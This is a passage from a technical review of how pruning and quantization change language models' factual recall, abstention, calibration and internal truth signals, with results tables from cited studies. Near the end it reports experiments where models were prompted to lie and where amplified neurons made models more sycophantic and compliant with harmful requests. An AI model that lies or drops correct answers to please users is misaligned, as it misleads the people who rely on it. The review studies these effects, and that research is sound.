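| WebQuestions, question only | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with evidence | Weights or prompt | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with evidence | Weights or prompt | 60% |
| DissentQA, with a made-up answer | Prompt | 70% |

Models tolerate more pruning on tests that depend less on memory. When the text supplied a made-up answer, OPT-30B's accuracy rose by 9.7% after pruning. This supports the explanation for the summary results, since a model with a weaker memory of the real answer should be more likely to follow a text that contradicts it.

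Smaller models show the same pattern as pruned ones. Jin and colleagues compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. On questions without evidence, accuracy fell by more than 5% from the 30-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one. With evidence, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the 30-billion one. They conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, while a small set of weights can process many kinds of text in the prompt. If so, supplying documents to a heavily pruned model works better than trying to preserve all the facts it stored.

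### Recall in newer models

More recent measurements also show recall falling faster than multiple-choice scores. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) pruned Qwen3-8B to about 43% sparsity and tested it on MMLU and on FreebaseQA, a set of 20,358 factual questions. The baseline was magnitude pruning that removes four of every eight neighbouring weights. In the paper's proposed method, another language model sets how much to remove from each layer, using scores based partly on Wanda. The software undoes any step that raises perplexity by more than 15%.

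| | Original | Magnitude pruning | Uneven pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.4% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| FreebaseQA | 50.6% | 1.3% | 25.2% |

With magnitude pruning, the model still scored 11 points above guessing on MMLU but could produce almost none of the facts. Uneven pruning preserved half of them. However, it differs from the baseline in how it scores weights, how freely it can choose which weights to delete, and how much it prunes each layer. There was no comparison with Wanda at the same sparsity in every layer, so the result doesn't show that choosing the right layers preserved the facts.

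Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed whole neurons from the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics fell steadily as he removed more neurons. But when he removed 40% of these neurons from the smaller model, its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about form, rose from 10.4% to 15.2%. Both IFEval scores are low because these were base models without instruction training, but the model's ability to follow such instructions did not depend on the neurons he removed.

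Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also rose as MMLU scores fell. Martra attributes this to the scoring. The version he used measures how much probability a model gives to the true options, so a model's score can rise when it gives less probability to popular falsehoods, even if it has learned nothing true. Pruning methods designed to protect truthfulness, such as the one by Fu and colleagues, therefore need to be checked on other tests too.

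Which neurons Martra removed mattered as much as how many. He ranked them by the range of their incoming weights. Three other ranking rules, also based only on the weights, ruined the 1-billion-parameter model when he removed just 10% of its neurons.

### Lost answers and demoted answers

A pruned model may still store a fact that it gets wrong. Models normally write the token with the highest score, so a correct answer that drops to second place doesn't appear in the output. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B after Wanda had removed half its weights. They asked 200 questions in each of nine languages, each with a passage, and compared the model's free answers with its choices from a list.

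The original model answered some questions correctly both when choosing from options and when writing the answer itself. For 27% of these questions, the pruned model could still choose the right option but could no longer write it. In these cases, the pruned model typically ranked the first token of the correct answer third or fourth out of about 152,000 tokens. On a subset of the questions, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always used its top-ranked token. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

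Some of the answers counted as errors may not be wrong. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the question is when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is vaguer but consistent with the first answer. Their scoring counts the pruned model's answer as an error because it requires the wording of the answer key.

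Every prompt contained the passage, so the experiment shows demotion in reading but provides little evidence about recall from the weights. It also qualifies the finding that reading survives 50% sparsity, because accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili. The larger drop in Swahili is probably due in part to the English calibration data, and calibrating on a mix of all nine languages reduced the damage. In the smaller Qwen3 models, accuracy fell at least as much when choosing an answer from a list as when writing one, which looks more like real loss than demotion.

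*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) similarly attributes part of the damage from removing larger structures to a lost ability to respond coherently. This loss can make error counts misleadingly low. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) starts with models that have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each block, and builds smaller ordinary models from a selection of them. The most accurate version made knowledge errors in 4.2% of its outputs, compared with 12.5% for a model made by pruning an ordinary one. A baseline called Random FFN had the lowest rate, 2.6%, because most of its outputs were too broken to contain a factual claim.

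### Removing whole layers

Gromov and colleagues found that removing layers left MMLU scores flat but immediately worsened performance on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and the passage completions of HellaSwag. The MMLU result is largely why removing layers is thought to do little harm. They suggest that the deeper layers aren't essential for storing knowledge but are needed for reasoning. They also considered whether the problem was having to write many tokens before answering, but MMLU scores stayed similarly flat when the model had to write out its reasoning first, which counts against that explanation.

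Recent studies support earlier evidence that removing layers can harm reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can sharply reduce performance in mathematics and programming, and that the sensitive layers are in different positions in different model families. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B sharply lowered their scores on GSM8K.

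The evidence on knowledge is weaker because MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The Qwen3-8B results on FreebaseQA show that a model can score above chance on MMLU even when it can hardly produce any facts. MMLU scores could therefore stay flat despite a large loss of recall, and ruling out such a loss would require a test without answer options.

Pruning can also lower multiple-choice scores. Su and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Qwen3-1.7B and used a linear map to compensate. The model's average on five tests of science questions and common sense fell from 60.0% to between 44% and 46%, depending on the method. Random guessing would score 35%, so the model lost more than half of its margin over guessing. The method with the best perplexity had the lowest average, so perplexity was a poor guide to which layers to remove.

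### Feed-forward layers compared with attention

If facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward layers, damage there should hurt recall more than equal damage to the attention layers. Namburi and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They compressed the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both, in models ranging from BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, to the chatbot Vicuna-7B. Knowledge fell quickly once they had pruned more than half the weights. With 30% to 50% of the weights pruned, pruning the feed-forward layers did more harm in BERT and its relatives, but pruning attention did more harm in models like Vicuna, which write text from left to right as current chatbots do.

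These comparisons prune the same percentage of the feed-forward and attention layers, but the feed-forward layers have more weights. Vicuna-7B has 4.3 billion weights in its feed-forward layers and 2.1 billion in attention, so pruning 40% of each deletes about 1.7 billion and 0.9 billion weights respectively. In BERT, the ratio of feed-forward to attention weights is three to one. Feed-forward pruning could therefore do more harm in BERT only because it deletes more weights. That can't explain the Vicuna result, because attention pruning did more harm there while deleting about half as many weights. Namburi and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward layers have more weights than they need.

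Jin and colleagues found the opposite in LLaMA-13B, a close relative of Vicuna. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. On a task that the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, the two kinds of pruning did about equal harm.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Namburi and colleagues tested Vicuna on yes/no questions, physical common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. These tasks don't require the model to produce a stored fact, whereas TriviaQA does. The pruning methods also differed. Namburi and colleagues deleted the smallest weights, while Jin and colleagues used SparseGPT, which takes the inputs into account.

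Jin's result is the better evidence that feed-forward layers matter for recall, but it too compares pruning the same fraction of weights from each part. Feed-forward layers hold about twice as many weights as attention in this model, so pruning them removes about twice as many. The same imbalance made no difference on the task learned from the prompt, which is evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. A decisive test would delete the same number of weights from each part and then measure recall.

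Namburi and colleagues also rounded each part to 8 bits. The table shows the BERT models' accuracy on T-REx, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, and Vicuna's average on the three tests.

| | Full precision | Attention at 8 bits | Feed-forward at 8 bits | Both at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.3% | 29.9% | 16.6% | 11.5% |
| BERT-large | 30.5% | 30.5% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.9% | 73.7% | 59.4% | 55.7% |

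For current methods that round only the weights, these results are weak evidence that feed-forward layers need extra bits. Rounding the feed-forward layers lowered Vicuna's score by 14.5 points, while rounding attention lowered it by 0.2, and a two-to-one difference in size is far too small to explain that gap. But good 8-bit methods barely reduce scores, so the damage probably came from the way this method rounds activations. A few activations are very large, which makes the rounding of the rest coarser. With rounded feed-forward layers, Vicuna scored 54.4% on the yes/no questions, below the 62.1% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. A model that does worse than a constant answer is malfunctioning, so its score can't show where it stores facts.

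### Improving recall by deleting part of a matrix

The case for extra precision assumes that a matrix closer to the original gives better answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found exceptions with a method called LASER, which deletes part of a single matrix. It begins with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

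Each component responds to one input direction, v, and produces output along one direction, u, with strength σ. LASER keeps the strongest components and deletes the rest. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of matrix, layer and fraction of components to delete. For each task, they chose the best combination using a fifth of the questions and tested it on the others.

Deleting components from feed-forward matrices raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 13.1% to 24.0% on CounterFact, a set of simple facts such as a person's mother tongue. The gains came mostly from facts that were rare in the model's training data. Reducing the matrices helped from about layer 20 onwards but did harm in early layers. Deleting components from attention brought smaller gains.

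Sharma and colleagues propose that the weak components contain conflicting answers that outweigh the right one. In an invented example, suppose the strong components add 2.0 to the score of "French" and 1.5 to that of "the", while the weak ones subtract 0.5 from "French" and add 0.6 to "the". "The" then wins by 2.1 to 1.5 with the full matrix, but removing the weak components lets "French" win by 2.0 to 1.5. Consistent with this, on the questions GPT-J got right only after LASER was applied, its original answer was often a word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components, the model produced such words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another language.

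The improvement is also less impressive as a cure for hallucination because "the" is not a false statement and could begin a correct answer that the one-token test would miss. Llama-2 7B, a stronger model, gained only two points on CounterFact, from 35.6% to 37.6%. On HotPotQA, which asks for longer answers, GPT-J did not improve. LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

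LASER shows that more precision doesn't always protect facts, since a model sometimes recalls them better with a less exact copy of a matrix. This doesn't mean rounding would help, because rounding also disturbs the strong components, and Sharma and colleagues chose each deletion for a specific task. Their results suggest that errors in early feed-forward layers could do more harm than errors in late ones. If rounding follows the same pattern, giving every feed-forward layer the same extra precision would waste some memory.

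## Whether a compressed model can still tell what is true and what it does not know

When compression destroys a fact, the model makes a factual error only if it answers anyway. The number of false statements therefore depends on how compression affects abstention, confidence and the internal states that distinguish true statements from false ones. All three mostly survive 4-bit quantization in models with several billion parameters, but they shift unpredictably in small models. They deteriorate at 3 bits or 50% sparsity.

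### How often models abstain

The most direct measurements of abstention use BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, a short passage mentions a man and a woman at an engineering event, and the model has to identify the engineer. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is "unknown". *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models on 12,148 such unanswerable questions at five levels of precision. On average, the models chose "unknown" 76.4% of the time at full precision and 63.1% at 3 bits. The rate fell with each reduction in precision for all three models.

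Rath and Maliakkal's results look more like general damage to the quantized models' choices than a specific loss of caution. They conclude that the models fall back on stereotypes, but stereotyped answers rose only from 17.5% to 24.2%, which accounts for about half of the lost abstentions. The other half must have become answers naming the person who did not fit the stereotype, so the models were guessing more in both directions. On questions where the original model nearly always gave the stereotyped answer, the rate of such answers fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits.

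The next table shows how often the quantized version gave the stereotyped answer at least once on questions where the original model never gave it in five attempts.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

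The low rates at 8 bits suggest that random variation between attempts explains little of the change at 3 bits. Perplexity predicted the changes poorly. Mistral's perplexity rose least at 3 bits, but its answers changed almost three times as often as Qwen's.

Smaller models don't consistently abstain less. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested ten models with 135 million to 12 billion parameters, each quantized in five ways. Some of the BBQ questions it used could be answered from the passage, so choosing "unknown" was a mistake. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3 1.7B made this mistake less often than at full precision but gave more biased answers. SmolLM2 1.7B did the opposite with 8-bit weights and activations. It gained 11.3 points of accuracy by correctly choosing "unknown" but lost about as many on questions it should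 have answered, so its overall accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%.

Paxton and colleagues repeated each test with five wordings of the prompt. Mistaken abstention changed in the same direction under every wording in only 13 of the 50 combinations of model and method. If the directions were coin tosses, about three combinations would agree by luck, so some of the effects are real, but a result from a single prompt is weak evidence about how quantization changes abstention.

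BBQ tests whether a model notices that a passage lacks the answer, not whether a model that has lost a fact abstains when asked to recall it. The closest evidence on recall comes from TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) had models write their own answers to its questions and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative.

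| Model | Precision | Not truthful | Not informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Full | 32.2% | 42.5% |
| | 4 bits, AWQ | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| | 4 bits, GPTQ | 35.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 39.9% | 72.5% |
| | 4 bits, AWQ | 40.4% | 76.7% |
| | 4 bits, GPTQ | 40.8% | 76.3% |
| | 2 bits, two variants | 40.3% and 43.8% | 55.8% and 70.9% |

At 4 bits, both models gave slightly more false answers and slightly more uninformative ones. One 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B became much more informative with almost no change in truthfulness. But these figures are not a reliable measure of abstention. For Llama-3.1-8B at full precision, the shares of false and uninformative answers add up to more than 100%, so GPT-4o must have judged some answers to be both. A better test would count how often the compressed model abstains on questions that the original model answers correctly from memory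 but the compressed model no longer does.

### Close decisions flip first

A model is most likely to change its decision about whether to answer when the decision was already close. Suppose the original model scores its preferred option higher than the runner-up by a gap g, and quantization changes the two scores by e₁ and e₂. The order reverses if

e₂ − e₁ > g

For example, a model might score "answerable" at 2.0 and "unanswerable" at 1.8. An error that lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.10 reverses the decision, because the combined shift of 0.25 is larger than the gap of 0.2. The same error would not change the decision if the original scores were 4.0 and 1.0.

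Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, used this reasoning to choose calibration data for GPTQ. They filled three quarters of the data with questions on which the full-precision model was nearly undecided, and the rest with ordinary samples. They quantized eight models to 4 bits and tested them on SQuAD2, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The quantized models made the same decision as the originals 74% of the time when calibrated on ordinary Wikipedia text, and 85% of the time when calibrated on the new mixture.

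One very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, distorts these averages. Without it, agreement under the new mixture was 93.6%, which implies that quantization reversed most of its decisions, leaving it in agreement with its original on only about 24% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The benefit also depends on the quantization method. With AWQ, both kinds of calibration data gave about 85% agreement, and ordinary text gave slightly more correct decisions (64.7% against 63.0%). Preserving the original model's uncertainty does not necessarily make the quantized model more accurate, because some of that uncertainty was misplaced.

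### Confidence

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. If confidence matches accuracy, the model is right on about 80% of the questions where its confidence is 80%. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in several models, mostly with 3 to 7 billion parameters, at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. They sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into groups of equal size and averaged the gap across the groups.

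Confidence usually changed little, though it tended to fall slightly at 4 bits. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew for some models and shrank for others, and Singh and Sajjad judge the differences too small to make quantized models unreliable. But at 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's confidence fell by 13% on a test of toxic language and by 11% on one of physical common sense. Its accuracy on the toxic-language test fell by a similar 14%.

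Yang and colleagues report worse results than Singh and Sajjad, but they counted how often the match got worse, while Singh and Sajjad measured how much it changed. Across 72 combinations of model and test, standard 4-bit methods worsened the match in 58% to 67% of cases. If quantization had no effect, about half would have worsened by chance. Both results can be true if quantization does slightly more harm than good and most changes are small.

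Confidence can help a model decide when to abstain only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has confidence that matches its accuracy perfectly but gives no clue about which answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues found a more worrying change in quantized models, which often became less confident in their right answers while staying confident in wrong ones on six multiple-choice tests. Like Singh and Sajjad, they scored short answers or listed options, so neither study shows how confident a model is when it writes out a name or date it has only partly learned.

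Software can also make a model abstain by withholding answers whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A threshold chosen for the original model may not suit the quantized one, so *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recalculates it from the quantized model's scores. In tests on school science questions, this kept the error risk of three models below a 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Quantization affected the share of questions answered more than the error risk, because one model was more uncertain at 4 bits and more of its answers exceeded the threshold.

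### Reading truth from internal states

A model may produce a false statement even though its internal states contain evidence against it. Researchers look for such evidence with a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal states. They give the model statements already labelled true or false, such as "The moon orbits around the Earth", and record the residual stream at the last token of each statement. The probe then learns to calculate

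P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

where a is the recorded vector, w holds one learned weight for each number in that vector, and b is a learned constant. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers usually test it on a topic they left out of training. A probe trained on statements about cities and chemical elements, for example, might have to judge Spanish translations, which prevents it from succeeding by memorizing words associated with one topic.

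A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four models at 16, 8 and 4 bits about their own precision, and the models could not answer reliably. Yet a linear probe could identify the precision almost perfectly from the residual stream after the first quantized layer. A compressed model could similarly carry a signal that a statement is false and still assert the statement.

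### Pruning and the layers where truth is most visible

In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu and colleagues tested how well probes work on Llama-3.1-8B after pruning with Wanda. They first measured how clearly each layer (a whole block) separates true statements from false ones. For each dimension of the residual stream, they divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them, then averaged the ratios. Separation was clearest around layers 10 to 15 at every sparsity. It weakened as they removed more weights, and was much weaker at 65% sparsity.

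This suggested a remedy similar to giving important layers more bits. Fu and colleagues' rule, SWL, keeps more weights in the layers with the best separation and prunes the others harder, so that overall sparsity stays at 50%. They compared it with an existing rule, OWL, which keeps more weights in layers with many outliers, meaning weights whose Wanda score is several times the layer's average. Their final method, TPLO, starts from the SWL allocation, replaces the values for the first ten layers with those from OWL, and shifts the result to restore 50% sparsity.

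The table shows average probe accuracy on 12 sets of statements. Fu and colleagues trained new probes for each pruned model and calibrated the pruning either on web text alone or on web text mixed with expanded TruthfulQA answers. The unpruned model scored 93.2%.

| Pruning rule | Layers that keep more weights | Web text | Web text and TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | None | 85.6% | 85.6% |
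| SWL | Those with the best separation | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| OWL | Those with the most outliers | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| TPLO | A combination of SWL and OWL | 87.9% | 88.7% |

SWL, which keeps more weights in the layers where truth was most visible, made detection slightly worse than pruning every layer equally. This is probably because it pruned the early layers hardest, and the probe reads the residual stream at layer 12, which contains the outputs of all earlier layers. The extra weights SWL kept after layer 12 could not help, because later layers do not affect what the probe reads. TPLO differs from SWL mainly in how it treats the first ten layers, so its higher accuracy supports this explanation.

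The separation signal itself contributed little. With web text alone, TPLO scored only 0.1 points higher than OWL, so nearly all of its advantage over Wanda came from the outliers. With the mixed calibration data, its lead over OWL was 1.2 points. Even the best result, 88.7%, recovered well under half of the accuracy lost to pruning.

The same mistake could undermine a mixed-precision scheme. A layer where a fact is easy to read may only be carrying what earlier layers computed, so taking bits from those earlier layers to give it more could make recall worse. It would be safer to compress each layer in turn, measure the effect on the model's answers, and assign bits accordingly.

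Better probe accuracy also does not necessarily mean more truthful output. Fu and colleagues report that adding TruthfulQA answers to the calibration data slightly improved the pruned models' TruthfulQA scores, but that gain is hard to interpret because the calibration text came from the same benchmark.

### Internal signals after quantization

Quantizing to 4 bits does less damage than pruning half the weights. *Quantized but Deceptive?* also asked models directly whether simple statements were true or false. The table shows their accuracy on statements without negation, such as one that says which country a city is in.

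| Model | Full precision | 4 bits, AWQ | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 95.1% | 85.1% and 68.5% (two variants) |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

The larger models kept almost all of their accuracy even at 2 bits, but on more complicated statements accuracy sometimes fell at 4 bits. On statements that joined two claims with "and", Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but did not fall with GPTQ.

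The paper's title refers to a further experiment in which the prompt told models to lie. Such prompts often made quantized models call true statements false and false ones true, but they had the same effect at full precision. A model that gives false answers after being told to lie is also following its instructions, so the experiment does not show that quantization makes models deceptive. More relevant here, linear probes on the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B separated true statements from false ones with nearly perfect accuracy under both honest and deceptive prompts, and the results were almost identical at 16 and 4 bits. Quantization therefore preserved the information that distinguishes true from false, at least for simple and well-known facts.

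Probes also work on harder material. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) trained them on three 4-bit models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It measured how often a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best layers scored about 0.91 on TruthfulQA and nearly 1.0 on HaluEval, a set of correct and invented answers based on supplied information. In Llama and Mistral, these layers were usually near the middle of the network, close to where Fu and colleagues found the best separation in the pruned model.

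These scores show that a usable signal exists at 4 bits, but Aiersilan did not compare them with scores at full precision, so we can't tell how much of it quantization removed. The benchmarks also supplied the answers, and a probe that can recognize those false answers may do worse on mistakes the model itself is likely to make. On HaluEval, where another language model wrote the false answers, the probe may also have picked up differences in style.

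Another way to detect hallucinations is to sample several answers and check whether they disagree. In Aiersilan's experiment this did no better than chance, but the method sampled answers from the question alone, without using the supplied answer it was supposed to judge. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, applied a sampling method to the models' own answers and report that it remained reliable across quantization levels.

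### Neurons that predict hallucination

The signal can be concentrated in very few feed-forward neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that contribute more when a model gives a wrong answer. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly. They divided the size of each neuron's output by the size of the whole layer's output while the model was writing the answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict wrong answers from these ratios, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

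The selected neurons made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B they made up 0.002%, or about ten out of roughly 460,000. Probes using the selected neurons identified wrong answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of random neurons. Probes using the selected neurons also worked on questions about things that do not exist, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was only 43%.

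Gao and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that these neurons promote a general tendency to give users what they ask for, which includes inventing answers. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the tendency seems to begin in pretraining.

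The experiments did not compare any model before and after compression, so they do not show whether rounding or pruning weakens these neurons, strengthens them or leaves them unchanged. Since there are so few, keeping their weights at 16 bits would take almost no extra memory. But this probably would not reduce hallucination, because it would preserve the original model's tendency to answer when it should abstain and would not protect facts stored in other neurons.

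## How feed-forward layers store and recall facts

The argument for giving feed-forward layers extra bits assumes that they work as a memory, in which each neuron responds to a pattern in the input and adds an associated vector to the residual stream. Experiments support much of this idea, but they also show that attention layers help recall facts and can store them, so it is less clear which layers should get the extra bits.

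### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the older kind of feed-forward layer, with two weight matrices, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + ..., where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the vector from the stream. Neuron i has a key kᵢ, its row of the input matrix K, and a value vᵢ, its row of the output matrix V. The product x · kᵢ is large when x points in the same direction as the key. The function f sets negative products to zero, and the result, mᵢ, scales the neuron's value. The layer's output is therefore a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the input. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula with added constants, called biases, and puts the usual number of neurons at four times the number of stream dimensions.

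In the gated layers of current models, each neuron has two keys, one in the gate projection and one in the up projection, and its value is in the down projection. The coefficient on that value can be negative, so a neuron can subtract its value as well as add it.

Any network of this shape fits the formula, so evidence that it acts as a memory must come from what its keys and values contain. Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 sentence openings that produced the largest coefficients and asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least three openings. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 65% to 80% of the openings fitted a pattern. Most patterns in the first nine layers concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while most in later layers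 concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

Multiplying a value by the model's final matrix, as if the value were the finished residual stream, gives each word a score. In the last six layers, the top-scoring word matched the next word in the example that most strongly activated the corresponding key in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the first ten layers, the match rate was close to zero, possibly because early layers write their output in a form that the final matrix cannot decode.

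These results show that many neurons link a pattern to likely next words. They are weaker evidence about facts, because a key that responds to "substitutes" encodes word usage rather than knowledge about the world, and the experiment did not test whether the model could state any fact.

These results also give little reason to expect each fact to be stored in a single neuron. For a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons had nonzero coefficients, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

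### Two facts in one matrix

A small invented example shows how one set of weights can hold several facts. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, and the vectors for France and Japan are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The matrix should turn France into Paris, (2, 1), and Japan into Tokyo, (−1, 2).

Multiplying each number in a pair's key by each number in its value produces a grid called an outer product. Adding the grids for the two pairs gives the matrix that stores them both.

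| | France → Paris | Japan → Tokyo | Stored matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.2, 0.6 | −0.8, 1.6 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| Row 2 | 1.6, 0.8 | 0.6, −1.2 | 2.2, −0.4 |

To read a fact back, multiply each row by the matching number in the key and add the results:

- France: 0.6 × (0.4, 2.2) + 0.8 × (2.2, −0.4) = (2.0, 1.0), which is Paris
- Japan: 0.8 × (0.4, 2.2) − 0.6 × (2.2, −0.4) = (−1.0, 2.0), which is Tokyo

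Both readings are exact because the two keys are at right angles, with a dot product of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Each of the four weights contains a contribution from both facts, so an error in any of them changes both answers.

Adding a third fact, Norway → Oslo, can interfere with the others. If Norway is (1, 0), its dot product with France is 0.6, so reading France returns Paris plus 0.6 times Oslo. Two dimensions have room for only two keys at right angles, but real streams have thousands of dimensions, where many more vectors can be nearly at right angles. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simplified transformer that relies on these near-right angles. It replaces the feed-forward layer with a single matrix of outer products, each of which links a word to a possible next word and is weighted by the logarithm of the probability that the second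 word follows the first.

Without f, a real feed-forward layer would reduce to the same thing, since K and V would merge into one matrix, the sum of one outer product per neuron. f reduces the interference between keys. Suppose each neuron subtracts 0.7 from its match before f sets negative numbers to zero. With France as the input, the France neuron's match of 1 becomes 0.3, while the Norway neuron's match of 0.6 becomes 0, so Oslo no longer contributes to the answer. A larger value vector can make up for the smaller coefficient. Reducing interference this way lets a layer with four times as many neurons as dimensions keep its memories reasonably separate.

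### Recall in three stages

A question usually names a subject, such as a company, and asks for one property of it, such as its owner. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model combines the subject and the requested property. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They then disabled parts of each model and measured what changed.

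In the first stage, early layers collect information about the subject at its last token, here "Music". Geva, Bastings and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at this position by the final matrix and took the 50 top-scoring words. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at this position in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

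The measure is loose because it counts related words rather than true properties. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included "Bangkok" and "Thailand" as well as "Jakarta". Even so, a difference between 88% and 30% is strong evidence that the early feed-forward layers supply most of this information.

In the second stage, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt, where the model writes the answer. In the third, attention at that position takes the answer from the enriched subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found this order by preventing the last position from attending to particular words over several consecutive layers. Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and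 upper layers.

In the third stage, attention does more than copy a finished answer. The researchers compared the word ranked highest by each layer's output with the word GPT-2 produced. The two matched in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, and in at least one feed-forward layer for 31.3%. Just before attention picked out the answer, the subject's vector ranked that answer about 1,000th on average. When the researchers gave the attention layers a less enriched version of the subject, taken from an early layer, attention picked out the answer up to 50% less often.

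On this account, recall depends on both feed-forward and attention layers. Damage to the early feed-forward layers degrades the description of the subject that later attention layers use. If those attention layers are damaged, the model may fail to extract the right answer even from a good description. Protecting only the feed-forward layers would guard against the first problem but not the second. The account also fits the LASER experiments on GPT-J, in which deleting components of feed-forward matrices was harmful in early layers but helpful in later ones.

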